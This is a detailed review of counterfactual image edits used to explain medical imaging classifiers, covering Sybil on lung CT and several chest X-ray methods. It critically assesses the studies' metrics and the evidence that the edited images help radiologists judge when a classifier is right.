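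A search can exploit this. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes how an attacker can target the pixels that survive the shrinking and use the discarded ones to hide the change. In a CT scan, the search also adjusts the same spot in neighbouring slices separately, so a change in one slice need not continue in the next.

### Rewriting the scan as blobs

*COGENT* (Rząsa, Zabdyr and colleagues, 2026) represents the patient's scan as many small three-dimensional blobs, and the search changes these blobs. It leaves Sybil unchanged and uses no generator trained on other people's scans.

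Each blob is a Gaussian, densest at its centre and fading smoothly outwards. Following the description in *GaussianPile* (2026), its density at a point x is

exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ is the centre and Σ is a 3 by 3 matrix that sets the blob's size in each direction and its orientation. In *FaCT-GS* (2026), which applies the idea to CT, 11 numbers describe a blob: three for position, three for size, four for rotation and one for density.

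COGENT uses the version in *MedGS* (Marzol, Kolton and colleagues, 2025), which treats the slices as parallel planes cutting through a cloud of blobs. The computer starts with 100,000 blobs and adjusts them for about 20 minutes, until the cloud's cross-sections at those planes reproduce the slices. A blob can shift and change size from plane to plane, which lets it follow a slanting structure. To keep blobs from collapsing onto single slices, the computer also mixes each pair of neighbouring slices and adds a penalty if the blobs reproduce the mixture badly at the level in between.

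The earlier worked example shows why this suppresses speckle. With 52 million voxels and 100,000 blobs, there are about 500 voxels per blob. Suppose one blob covers 500 voxels evenly, and each voxel has a weight of 0.001 with a random sign. A search over voxels can brighten or darken each one separately, so changing them all by one grey level raises the score by 0.5. Brightening the blob by one grey level brightens all 500 voxels together, so the positive and negative weights mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.02. If all the weights have the same sign, changing the blob gives the full 0.5. A search over blobs therefore gains most where the classifier responds in the same way to a whole patch of tissue.

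This makes the change spatially coherent within each blob, but neighbouring blobs can still change in opposite directions. The blobs also contain no information about other people's lungs, so nothing steers the result towards tissue that could exist. Even a generator that does contain such information doesn't guarantee a plausible result. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) tested several searches that work inside a generator, as the one in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) does, and many of the results were still adversarial examples.

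### How COGENT moves Sybil's score

COGENT starts from a scan and a tumour mask, which marks the tumour's voxels. It fits the blobs, selects those inside the mask and freezes the rest. It then turns the blobs back into slices, stacks them and feeds them to Sybil. Every step is differentiable, so COGENT can calculate how a small change to any selected blob would affect the score.

The score, s, is Sybil's raw output for one year, or the average over all six years, before conversion to a probability. That conversion flattens near 0 and 1, which would leave the search with almost no gradient. To raise the risk, the computer minimises −s. To reach a chosen value t, it minimises (s − t)², the squared penalty used by Wachter and colleagues.

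Their distance term is missing. A fixed limit replaces it, through projected gradient descent, a standard method for making adversarial examples. At each step, every adjustable number θ changes as follows:

θ ← Π(θ − α · sign(gradient))

The step size is α, and Π pulls θ back if it moves more than ε from its starting value. This limit keeps each blob close to its original form, which is not quite the same as keeping the image close to the original.

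Rząsa and colleagues ran ten steps at each of five limits. The predicted probability moved by a total of 3.8 percentage points at a limit of 0.1, 19.1 at 0.5 and 47.7 at 4.0. Raising the limit fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, produced almost exactly five times the effect, which seems to contradict their conclusion that very small changes fall below a threshold of Sybil's sensitivity. They do not report how often an edit brought the score to its intended value, so the method's validity is unknown.

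Rewriting the scan may also change the score before any edit. *FaCT-GS* found that blobs reproduce a CT scan about as faithfully as a stack of compressed JPEG images. Sybil's scores are sensitive to slice thickness and to the filter used to reconstruct the scan, according to *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction*. A fair test would first compare the original scan's score with that of the rewritten, unedited scan, but Rząsa and colleagues report no such comparison.

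### How much does the localisation score show?

Rząsa and colleagues got scattered speckle when they changed voxels directly and a compact change at the lesion when they changed blobs. They then ranked the blobs by how much each had changed and compared the most altered regions with the tumour mask. COGENT's localisation score was 0.284. GradCAM, which makes a heat map from a network's internal responses, scored 0.081, the best of the five established methods. A map of the plain gradient scored 0.070.

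RRA usually stands for relevance rank accuracy. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) defines it as the share of an explanation's K highest-ranked pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. By this definition, COGENT's score of 0.284 means that 28% of its highest-ranked pixels were in the tumour. But Rząsa and colleagues expand RRA as "Relative Random Area" and describe a comparison with a random baseline, so the exact meaning of the score is uncertain.

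The larger problem is that the search could change only blobs inside the tumour, so anything it found had to be there, while the other methods could highlight any part of the scan. If GradCAM's map were restricted to the same mask, its score would rise too, without GradCAM explaining Sybil any better. Rząsa and colleagues write that a poor match with the tumour would suggest that Sybil relies on features elsewhere, but a search restricted to the tumour can't show this.

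It is odd, then, that the score is so far below 1. Some of the gap could arise because blobs extend beyond the edge of the mask and the most altered ones may cover only part of the tumour. The measured runs may also have used a wider mask. The diagram of the method shows only the tumour's blobs being kept, but the text refers more loosely to "anatomical masks". If the mask covered the whole lung, 0.284 would be much stronger evidence that Sybil responds to the tumour. The comparison needs repeating with every blob in the scan free to change.

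COGENT scored close to the older methods on the other measures. For example, it scored 0.655 for how concentrated the explanation is, compared with 0.657 for GradCAM and 0.670 for integrated gradients.

### What the radiologist's ratings mean

An experienced radiologist rated the edits from +2 to −2. Positive ratings meant weaker signs of malignancy, such as a smaller or less complex tumour, and negative ratings meant stronger signs of progression. The ratings were positive in 40% of cases, neutral in 40% and negative in 20%.

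Rząsa and colleagues do not give the number of cases. The percentages would fit five cases (two positive, two neutral and one negative) or fifty. The 95% confidence interval for the share of positive ratings would run from about 5% to 85% with five cases, and from about 26% to 55% with fifty.

They also do not say whether the search aimed to raise or lower the risk in the rated cases, though COGENT can do both. If it always aimed to lower the risk, 40% of the edits looked like the intended improvement. In another 20%, the tumour looked worse even though the search was lowering Sybil's score, so those images would be closer to adversarial examples than to explanations. If it sometimes aimed to raise the risk, some negative ratings were successes and some positive ones were failures. Depending on the mix, anywhere from 0% to 60% of the ratings could have matched the intended direction.

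It is also unclear exactly which images the radiologist rated. COGENT highlights the 10% of blobs that changed most by setting them to a fixed value. If the rated images included this highlighting, the radiologist was partly judging it rather than the edit that moved Sybil's score. The radiologist also saw the tumour's outline and had no random edits of the same size to rate for comparison. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that the edits look like disease or recovery, and little evidence that they are in the right place.

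### Removing nodules from the scan

In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much the score changes when a nodule is removed entirely. They use a generator, but choose the edit themselves rather than searching for one that changes the score, so the classifier cannot push the generator towards speckle.

Their generator is a diffusion bridge, which starts from a scan with a hole in it instead of from noise. It fills the hole and leaves every voxel outside it unchanged. The researchers trained it on cubes of 64 by 64 by 64 voxels from the screening trial that also supplied Sybil's training data, with random smooth shapes cut out. They did not need to know where the nodules were, because nodules rarely take up more than 0.1% of the lung, so the generator nearly always fills a hole with healthy tissue.

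Two radiologists classified 40 cubes as real or synthetic. Twenty showed real healthy tissue, and in the other 20 the generator had removed something. The possibly altered region was always in the middle, so they knew where to look. Their accuracy was 57%, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. If both judged all 40 cubes, the confidence interval is roughly 46% to 68%, so they may have recognised some of the fakes. They also tended to answer "real". Sobieski and colleagues take this as a sign of quality, but such a bias pulls accuracy towards 50% even if the fakes are poor.

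With this tool, the researchers can make every version of a scan, with each possible combination of nodules present or removed. They then describe Sybil's raw score as

score ≈ μ + Σ φᵢ nᵢ + Σ φᵢⱼ nᵢ nⱼ

Here μ is the score with no nodules, nᵢ is 1 if nodule i is present and 0 if not, φᵢ is the effect of nodule i alone, and φᵢⱼ is the extra effect of nodules i and j appearing together. Suppose the score is −3 with no nodules, −1.5 with only A, −2.5 with only B and −0.5 with both. Then A adds 1.5, B adds 0.5, and having both adds another 0.5.

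The formula fitted most scans almost perfectly, and Sobieski and colleagues conclude that Sybil handles nodules as separate units. Part of this fit is automatic, because a scan with one nodule has two versions and the formula fits them with two numbers, while a scan with two nodules has four versions and four numbers. Only scans with three or more nodules therefore test the full formula, and the study's main collection averages about 1.5 marked nodules per scan (6,163 in 4,069 scans).

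### Electrodes, gown snaps and the edge of the lung

The more useful result is that removing the nodules barely lowered the predicted risk in many scans with confirmed cancer. In one of these scans, the effects of the nodules cancelled each other out, and the correct high risk came almost entirely from the rest of the scan. Some of what remains could be medically relevant, since lung damage such as emphysema also raises the risk of cancer. The score without nodules also tended to be higher for older patients, so Sybil may be responding to signs of age.

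Other influences were plainly shortcuts. The researchers took the regions that Sybil's attention weighted most heavily and had the generator replace each with whatever would most likely be there. In one patient without cancer, two heart-monitoring electrodes on the chest accounted for half of the predicted risk. In another, the metal snaps of a hospital gown raised the score, while the patient's chin, also in the scan, lowered it.

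When the researchers replaced random parts of the lung away from nodules and attention regions, the score hardly changed, so Sybil is not simply reacting to synthetic tissue inside the lung. This check did not cover the skin, where the electrodes were. The electrode and snap examples also come from individual patients, so how often such objects affect the score is unclear. Even so, COGENT could not have found them, because they lie far outside any tumour mask.

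Sobieski and colleagues also inserted nodules. They copied a real nodule from one patient's scan into another's, added noise and had the generator remove the noise, which blends the nodule into its new surroundings. Too little noise leaves the pasted edges visible, and too much turns the nodule into something else. The radiologists compared 110 pairs of original and inserted nodules at eleven noise levels, and the researchers chose a level of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only about ten pairs per level, the true failure rate could be as high as about 30% even if all ten had looked right.

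The team then placed 20 nodules at about 900 positions in each of 12 scans, for roughly 200,000 insertions. A nodule in the upper lungs raised the score more than the same nodule lower down. This agrees with established formulas for estimating cancer risk, which also assign a higher risk to nodules in that region.

Malignant nodules raised the score less when they were close to the pleura, the membrane around the lung, but benign nodules did not show this drop. Distance from the pleura explained only 7% of the variation in the effect, and 46% once the analysis allowed for differences between nodules. This matters because adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer, mostly starts near the edge of the lung.

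Sobieski and colleagues suspect that Sybil responds weakly to nodules near the pleura because the network adds zeros around the borders of its input, which can weaken its responses there. They did not test this, and the chest wall lies between the lung and the border of the scan, so the effect may not reach the pleura. Shifting the whole body within the frame would show whether the distance to the border matters. The generator may instead blend inserted nodules into the chest wall, making them harder to see. The radiologists' ratings can't rule this out because they were not broken down by position. But Sybil shows the same weakness with real nodules. In one patient, it gave almost no weight to a malignant nodule at the pleura in several consecutive yearly scans.

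## Chest X-rays: do altered images help radiologists judge a classifier?

In the retina and lung CT studies, doctors judged the altered images but were not asked to use them to decide whether to believe a particular output of the classifier, which is the decision an explanation is supposed to make easier. Two groups working with chest X-rays came closer to testing this. Both show the doctor a gradual change instead of a single altered image. In a short video, for example, the heart grows wider as the classifier's score for an enlarged heart rises. This suits chest X-rays because they project the whole chest onto one flat picture, where the ribs, vessels and heart overlap. A small difference between two still images is therefore easy to miss, and movement makes it easier to notice.

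### A generator with a dial

In *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2021) set out to explain a classifier that scores an X-ray from 0 to 1 for each of 14 findings. They focused on cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and oedema (fluid in the lungs).

Their generator is a conditional GAN, a GAN that receives an instruction along with its usual input, in this case the score that the altered image should get. An encoder compresses the patient's X-ray into 1,024 numbers, and the generator turns these numbers and the requested score into a new X-ray. The requested score takes ten values between 0 and 1, and the images for successive values become the frames of the video.

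The generator has to meet three requirements during training, and each has its own penalty.

The image must look like an X-ray. The GAN's second network, which is trained to tell generated images from real ones, also checks whether the image resembles real X-rays that receive the requested score from the classifier.

Each generated image must get the requested score from the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. A penalty grows with the gap between the requested and actual scores. Without it, the share of altered images whose cardiomegaly score moved as intended fell from 91% to 43%.

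The image must also keep the patient's anatomy and any devices, such as a pacemaker. For this, Singla and colleagues compare an X-ray x with its reconstruction x′ region by region:

Σⱼ (total error in region j ÷ number of pixels in region j) + device term

A separate network marks the lungs, the heart and the background. The error in each region is divided by the region's size, because an average over the whole image understates errors in small areas. If the heart fills 10% of the image and the generator is off by 20 grey levels per pixel there but exact everywhere else, the average error over the whole image is 2, while the sum of the regional averages is 20. The device term uses an object detector, a network that draws boxes around things such as pacemakers. It penalises the generator if the detector's confidence that the same box contains the object drops after reconstruction.

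This last penalty requires the generator to reproduce the original X-ray both when the dial is set to the score the X-ray already has and when the dial moves to another score and then back. The penalty never compares the altered image directly with the original, so in principle a pacemaker could fade when the dial moves to the new score and return when it moves back.

Altering the X-rays seems to remove many of the medical devices in them. The detector found the pacemaker in only 52% of the altered versions of X-rays that had one, and other hardware in 63%. With a plain whole-image comparison, the figures were 40% and 32%. The detector is only 80% accurate, so the true rates may differ.

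A pacemaker can vanish from an altered X-ray as the cardiomegaly score falls, and a doctor could easily conclude that the classifier relies on pacemakers. Singla and colleagues tested this by covering the pacemaker in 300 real X-rays that the classifier had labelled positive for cardiomegaly, filling the gap to match the surroundings. The score changed by 0.03 on average. For this classifier, the vanishing pacemaker is therefore usually an error by the image generator and doesn't explain the score, though the pacemaker could have mattered for a few patients despite the small average change.

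### Measuring the heart and the corner of the lung

Radiologists can check for an enlarged heart, or cardiomegaly, using the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the width of the heart divided by the greatest inner width of the chest. A ratio above 0.5 indicates cardiomegaly. Singla and colleagues calculated this ratio automatically for real and altered X-rays to see whether the heart's size changed with the classifier's score.

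For pleural effusion, the researchers used the costophrenic recess, the sharp lower corner of the lung where the ribs meet the diaphragm. Fluid collecting there makes the corner look blunt. Measuring the angle requires an expert to mark three points on each X-ray, so they trained an object detector on healthy and blunt corners and used its score for "healthy" instead.

The table gives the average for each group. "Negative" X-rays had a classifier score below 0.2 and "positive" ones a score above 0.8.

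| Measure | Real, negative | Real, positive | Negative altered to positive | Positive altered to negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiothoracic ratio | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Score for a healthy recess | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

All four changes go in the direction a doctor would expect and are very unlikely to be due to chance. Singla and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on clinically relevant features.

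The sizes of the changes are less reassuring. When the generator turned a negative X-ray into a positive one, the ratio rose by only 0.03 or 0.04, well under half the gap between real negative and positive patients. The average altered heart was at the borderline of 0.5, yet the classifier gave most of these images very high scores. Part of the score must therefore come from something other than the heart's width. It could be the heart's shape, which a doctor would also consider, or something unrelated, such as the brightness of the image. When the generator turned a positive X-ray into a negative one, it overshot and produced hearts narrower than those of real negative patients.

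The measure also can't show whether a change in the image reflects the classifier or the generator. X-rays with high cardiomegaly scores share many features, including some that the classifier may ignore. The GAN's second network compares the altered image with such X-rays, so training pushes the generator to draw all of these features. A wider heart in the video shows that wide hearts and high scores go together in the data. To find out whether the classifier uses heart width, one would have to change only the width.

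### Twelve residents watch the videos

Singla and colleagues then showed the videos to 12 radiology residents, doctors in specialist training. Each looked at six X-rays, two each with high, middling and low scores for cardiomegaly. For every X-ray, the residents gave their own diagnosis, learned the classifier's output and said whether they agreed with it. They then rated four conditions on a scale from 1 to 5.

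Participants always saw the classifier's output alone first. Three other conditions followed in random order. One added a saliency map, a heat map of the areas that matter most for the score. Another showed a loop of two images from a CycleGAN, which Singla and colleagues had trained to translate between X-rays with high and low scores, with no penalty for missing the requested score. The third showed the counterfactual video.

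| Statement the residents rated | Output alone | Saliency map | CycleGAN | Counterfactual video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understand how the AI made the assessment | 3.14 | 3.31 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| The changes are related to cardiomegaly | – | – | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| The images look like a chest X-ray | – | – | 4.55 | 4.24 |
| The images look like the same patient | – | – | 4.51 | 4.14 |

Only the video explanation raised the rating for understanding significantly above the rating for the output alone (p = 0.018). Its lead over the saliency map was not significant. The analysis treats the 72 answers for each condition as independent, but they came from only 12 people and six X-rays, so the p-values are less certain than they look.

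The CycleGAN did better on visual quality and identity preservation, largely because it often changed almost nothing in the X-ray. In 23 answers, residents said they saw no change. An unaltered X-ray looks real and still looks like the patient's, but it doesn't help explain the classifier's decision. Only 43% of the CycleGAN's cardiomegaly images changed the classifier's output as intended.

After each case, the residents chose the most helpful explanation. Singla and colleagues report that 57% of answers chose the counterfactual video, but their table of results gives 24%. The 57% is probably right. The shares in the table add up to only 63%, although each answer was a single choice, and with so few answers, 24% would not be significantly more than the saliency map's 18%.

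The written comments are more informative than the ratings. Residents criticised the saliency map for marking the middle of the heart but not its border, which they need to judge its width. In 33 answers, they wrote that the counterfactual video helped them understand the classifier's output, for instance by showing change at the borders. But 17 answers about the video mentioned changes in density or brightness that have nothing to do with heart size. Singla and colleagues suspect that the classifier relies on a shortcut, which would fit the small change in the cardiothoracic ratio.

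Other comments show that residents may give a rating of "I understand" without knowing how the AI reached its output. In 23 answers about the output alone, residents felt they understood it either because it was correct or because they assumed that the AI reasoned as they did. One wrote, "I agree, it is small and normal". Another assumed that the AI had measured the heart against the chest. They had seen only the output, so they had no evidence for this. A video that shows the heart widening would seem to confirm such an assumption whether or not it is true.

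The study also did not ask the residents to reconsider the classifier's output after watching the video, so it could not show whether the video helps a doctor catch a mistake.

### Latent shift: one gradient, one short film

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, did ask about mistakes. Their method is also much simpler. Singla and colleagues had to train a separate generator for each of the classifier's findings, and GANs are difficult to train. Latent shift needs only an ordinary autoencoder, which can be trained once and used with any classifier whose gradient can be computed.

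The encoder E turns the X-ray x into a code, z = E(x), and the decoder D turns a code back into an image. With the classifier f, the method has two lines:

z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

x′_λ = D(z_λ)

The gradient in the first line measures how much a small increase in each number in the code would raise the classifier's score. The computer moves the whole code a distance λ along the gradient and decodes the result. A positive λ exaggerates whatever raises the score, and a negative λ removes it. The computer repeats this step for a series of λ values to make the frames of a short looping video, but calculates the gradient only once.

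Cohen and colleagues describe this as the exact opposite of an adversarial attack, although both follow the classifier's gradient. The difference comes from the code, which has 4,608 numbers for an image of 50,176 pixels (224 by 224). Each number changes many pixels at once, so speckled positive and negative slopes mostly cancel, as they do for COGENT's blobs.

The size of the autoencoder's code therefore has to be chosen carefully. Cohen and colleagues found that a large code produced spotty changes that did not clearly alter the disease, while a very small one lost details such as the ribs. The changes made with large codes nevertheless overlapped more with the boxes experts had drawn around the disease, so the researchers doubt that this overlap is a good test of an explanation.

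The same limit makes the method less faithful, because the video cannot show a feature that the decoder cannot draw, even if the classifier relies on it. Cohen and colleagues measured part of this loss with a check that was missing for COGENT. They passed X-rays through the autoencoder without altering them and had the classifier score the results. The scores fell by 0.12 on average for X-rays with the disease and by 0.04 for those without it, so the autoencoder loses some of what the classifier responds to even before the image is altered.

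Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) ran into the same limit in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, using a related method that moves the code along a direction representing a clinical concept. The method worked for cardiomegaly but struggled with atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, which changes the image less. Overall, the method did not beat the baseline.

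The videos are also not always valid counterfactuals in the strict sense. The researchers chose the range of λ so that the score fell by 30% at one end and rose by 5% at the other. A score of 0.9 would therefore stay above 0.6, and the classifier's output would still be "diseased".

### Two radiologists and 240 predictions

To test the videos, Cohen and colleagues recruited two radiologists with 2 and 12 years of experience, at least one of whom appears to be a co-author. The radiologists read 240 X-rays, 40 for each of six findings. The classifier had predicted that the finding was present in every X-ray, but half of these predictions were false positives according to the dataset's labels.

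The radiologists saw each case twice, once with three conventional heat maps and once with the latent shift video and a heat map of its changes. Each time, they rated their confidence in the classifier's prediction from 1 to 5. With a perfect explanation, they would give a 5 to every correct prediction and a 1 to every false one.

Compared with the heat maps, the videos raised confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points (p = 0.01). Confidence in false predictions should have fallen, but it rose by 0.04 (p = 0.57). *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short paper on this experiment, calls this "only a small increase". The 2021 paper expresses more concern about overconfidence.

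The gap between the two changes, 0.11 points, is what matters for judging the classifier. If the 240 ratings of each kind were independent, their reported spread would give this gap a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.29. The experiment therefore does not show that the videos helped the radiologists tell correct predictions from false ones, even though only one of the two rises was significant.

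Two of the six findings had better results than the overall average. For masses, confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false ones. For atelectasis, it rose by 0.23 and fell by 0.03. Because all six findings had the same number of ratings, the average change for the other four (cardiomegaly, effusion, pneumothorax and lung opacity) can be calculated from the overall averages. It was a rise of about 0.1 for both correct and false predictions, so for these findings the videos made the radiologists slightly more confident whether or not the classifier was right. The gains for masses and atelectasis may be real, but each rests on 40 ratings of correct predictions and 40 of false ones, and the researchers singled them out after seeing all six results.

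Errors in the dataset's labels could have hidden a benefit, as Cohen and colleagues point out. If an X-ray labelled "no mass" did contain one, a radiologist was right to trust a classifier that found it. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured how often readers accepted an AI's mistakes. The rate fell from 15.6% to 7.8% when the researchers replaced the dataset's labels with an independent radiologist's and left out ambiguous images, and each change accounted for about half of the fall. The same corrections could widen or narrow the gap that Cohen and colleagues found.

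### The port and the chest tube

The experiment produced one convincing example of a radiologist catching a classifier's mistake. The classifier sometimes labelled an X-ray as showing a mass when the patient had a port, a small device under the skin for delivering drugs. In the video, the port shrank as the score for "mass" fell, so the radiologist could see that the classifier had responded to the port. This may be why the videos worked best for masses.

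The evidence about chest tubes is weaker. A pneumothorax is air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors drain it through a tube. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a tube, and a classifier can learn to use the tube as a shortcut. One of the radiologists wrote that they were sure the classifier sometimes did this. The same radiologist did not count a resolved pneumothorax, so some apparent mistakes may have been disagreements about the label.

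For pneumothorax, the classifier's most important pixels also barely overlapped with the areas that experts had marked, which fits this suspicion. The overlap was between 0.01 and 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, whichever explanation method the researchers used, compared with about 0.3 for cardiomegaly. But Cohen and colleagues suggest that the overlap could be low because the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung may be invisible at 224 by 224 pixels. The classifier might then be using a different sign of the disease or a shortcut other than the tube.

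Erasing the tube from real X-rays and scoring them again would be a direct test, as Singla and colleagues did with pacemakers. A video can suggest which object to erase, but it cannot replace this test, because the generator also learns associations from its own training images. Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022), in *CheXplaining in Style*, used another kind of GAN on chest X-rays, and one of their edits added a pacemaker to a healthy patient when the target was cardiomegaly. They conclude that the classifier had learned to associate pacemakers with heart disease. That is possible, but the edit could also come from their generator, which had learned from X-rays in which heart patients often have pacemakers. Singla and colleagues found that pacemakers had almost no effect on a classifier of the same general design, trained on different data. Atad and colleagues don't report testing their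 classifier this way.

Their radiologists had a more limited task than Cohen's. They listed the signs of each disease, then noted which ones appeared in altered versions of ten healthy X-rays. Most of the main signs appeared, so the edits were medically recognisable. The radiologists were not asked to decide whether the classifier was right about any patient.

### Trust in a classifier that is wrong half the time

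The most favourable results for counterfactual X-rays come from people without medical training. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) explains a classifier that separates X-rays of healthy lungs from those with the cloudy areas typical of pneumonia. It adds to a CycleGAN the penalty that Singla's comparison lacked, for altered images that the classifier does not assign to the other class. With the penalty, the share of altered images that changed the classifier's answer rose from 38% to 95%.

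The study recruited people online and analysed the answers of 118, only eight of whom had any experience in health care. Each person saw one type of explanation for 12 X-rays. A slider faded the X-ray into either its counterfactual or a version with the important areas highlighted by LIME or LRP, two common methods. Participants then predicted whether the classifier would classify the X-ray as pneumonia.

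Participants who saw counterfactuals predicted the classifier's answer much more accurately than the LRP and LIME groups. They were also more satisfied with the explanations, more often correctly described what the classifier responds to, and felt more able to detect pneumonia in future. They trusted the classifier more than the LRP group did, but not significantly more than the LIME group did (p = 0.07).

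Participants may have predicted the classifier's answers better with counterfactuals partly because a counterfactual shows the opposite of the classifier's answer. If the lungs become clearer as the slider moves, the classifier must have answered "pneumonia", and if they become cloudier, it must have answered "healthy". A participant who had learned this rule could predict most answers without understanding the classifier. The highlighted areas don't reveal the answer in this way, because both answers depend on the same parts of the lung.

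Predicting the classifier's answer is also a different task from judging whether it is correct. Mertes and colleagues deliberately chose twelve X-rays, six that the classifier got right and six that it got wrong. After each prediction, participants learned the classifier's answer but apparently not the correct diagnosis. Those who trusted the classifier more were therefore trusting one that was right only half the time on these images, and they had no way to find this out. In everyday use the classifier was 91.7% accurate, so some trust would be reasonable there, but participants did not learn that from the counterfactuals either.

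Mertes and colleagues found that the LIME group trusted the classifier almost as much as the counterfactual group did but understood it much less. They conclude that the LIME group's trust may be unjustified, and leave open whether the counterfactual group's trust was justified. They also doubt that the images would suit doctors, because the penalty changes each image until the classifier is certain of the new answer, and an expert may find such strong changes exaggerated.

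### Why more trust is not better judgement

A rise in trust is little evidence by itself that doctors are judging a classifier better. Suppose a doctor sees 100 predictions, half of them wrong, and accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The doctor makes 70 good decisions, accepting 40 correct predictions and rejecting 30 wrong ones. If an explanation makes the doctor 10 percentage points more likely to accept any prediction, the doctor accepts 45 correct predictions and rejects 25 wrong ones, which is still 70 good decisions.

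If the classifier is right 90 times out of 100, the same rise in trust increases the number of good decisions from 78 to 86. But telling the doctor that the classifier is usually right, without showing any images, would have helped as much. An explanation of an individual prediction is worth having only if it widens the gap between the rates at which the doctor accepts correct and wrong predictions. By this standard, Cohen's videos may have worked for masses and atelectasis, but they only raised trust for the other four findings.

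Even experienced doctors can follow wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

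An explanation could protect against this by exposing the mistake, or make it worse by making the mistake more convincing. Several studies of other kinds of explanation found the second effect. In *Proto-Caps*, six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with a network that explains its predictions with example images and scores for the nodule's attributes. The explanations made the radiologists more accurate when the network was right, but tended to increase wrong diagnoses when it was wrong. In a study described in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them notice the bias.

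Asking doctors whether they trust an AI is also inconclusive, since their answers can differ from what they do. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway. The residents in Singla's study gave only self-reported ratings.

### Clinician studies from 2025 and 2026

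Recent studies have tested explanations with more clinicians, but most of those explanations were not counterfactual. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians and medical students about chest X-rays, comparing eight explanations made from heat maps, boxes, written reports and chatbot answers. The participants liked a box with a report best, and rated heat maps as harder to understand than no explanation.

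Half of the AI diagnoses in the survey were wrong, and across all the explanation methods 50% of participants trusted the wrong ones. Even with the combination of methods participants liked best, 32% of their own diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and call this evidence "methodologically fragile" (*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*). Heat maps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinion of the AI, but their effect on decisions was unclear. In several studies, explanations based on examples or medical concepts improved both decisions and opinions. However, in an X-ray experiment that *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* also describes, explanations that pointed to features in the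 image helped radiologists more than example-based ones did.

Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as having a high risk of bias, and any with 10 to 19 as having at least a moderate risk. By that rule, Cohen's experiment with two radiologists has a high risk of bias, although it addressed a better question than most. Singla's experiment had enough residents that it could be rated moderate, but it did not measure their decisions.

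The largest recent study of counterfactual chest X-rays with medical participants is about teaching, not explaining a classifier. Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, recruited 26 medical students and 16 doctors. They used a causal model to alter real X-rays to show the same patient as healthy, with pneumonia or with pleural effusion. This type of model infers what is particular to the patient before changing the disease.

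In one task, participants saw a real X-ray and two altered versions of it, and had to pick the version that showed a named condition. They answered on a slider from 0 to 100, where 100 was fully correct and 50 meant no preference. The average score was 67.0, and scores were 6.8 points higher in the second half than in the first (p = 0.04). This improvement is a hopeful sign for teaching, but no group practised on ordinary X-rays, so the altered images may not be the cause.

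More confident participants were generally no more accurate. When participants had to pick the real image from a pair in which the real one showed an effusion and the altered one showed pneumonia, the more confident ones tended to do worse (r = −0.50). This supports the suspicion that confidence ratings, which Cohen's experiment also relied on, are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, adapted a large pretrained image model to chest X-rays and used the altered images to find and reduce a classifier's shortcuts. This may be a more promising use than showing the images to a doctor one at a time, because researchers can measure whether the classifier improves. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* asked four radiologists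 to tell synthetic X-rays from real ones, which tests only how realistic the images are. Kelly and colleagues leave to future work whether clinicians find their counterfactuals useful for auditing a classifier.

Nobody appears to have repeated Cohen's experiment with better images and more readers, though such a study would not need to be very large. If the videos widen the gap between confidence in correct and in false predictions by 0.11 points, and ratings vary as much as they did in 2021, about 1,300 ratings of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Eleven radiologists could provide them by reading the same 240 predictions, though the study might need a few more because ratings by the same person tend to resemble each other. The radiologists should also record a diagnosis each time so that the researchers can count mistakes.

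## Chest X-rays edited by text instruction: changes nobody asked for

The chest X-ray generators built by Singla, Cohen and their colleagues are guided by a classifier's score. Newer editors take an X-ray and a text instruction such as "add oedema", and return the X-ray with fluid in the lungs. In *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a radiologist and a radiology resident each judged 400 edited X-rays, and 93% of the 800 looked realistic to them. Six of the eight findings appeared on request in 89% to 99% of cases.

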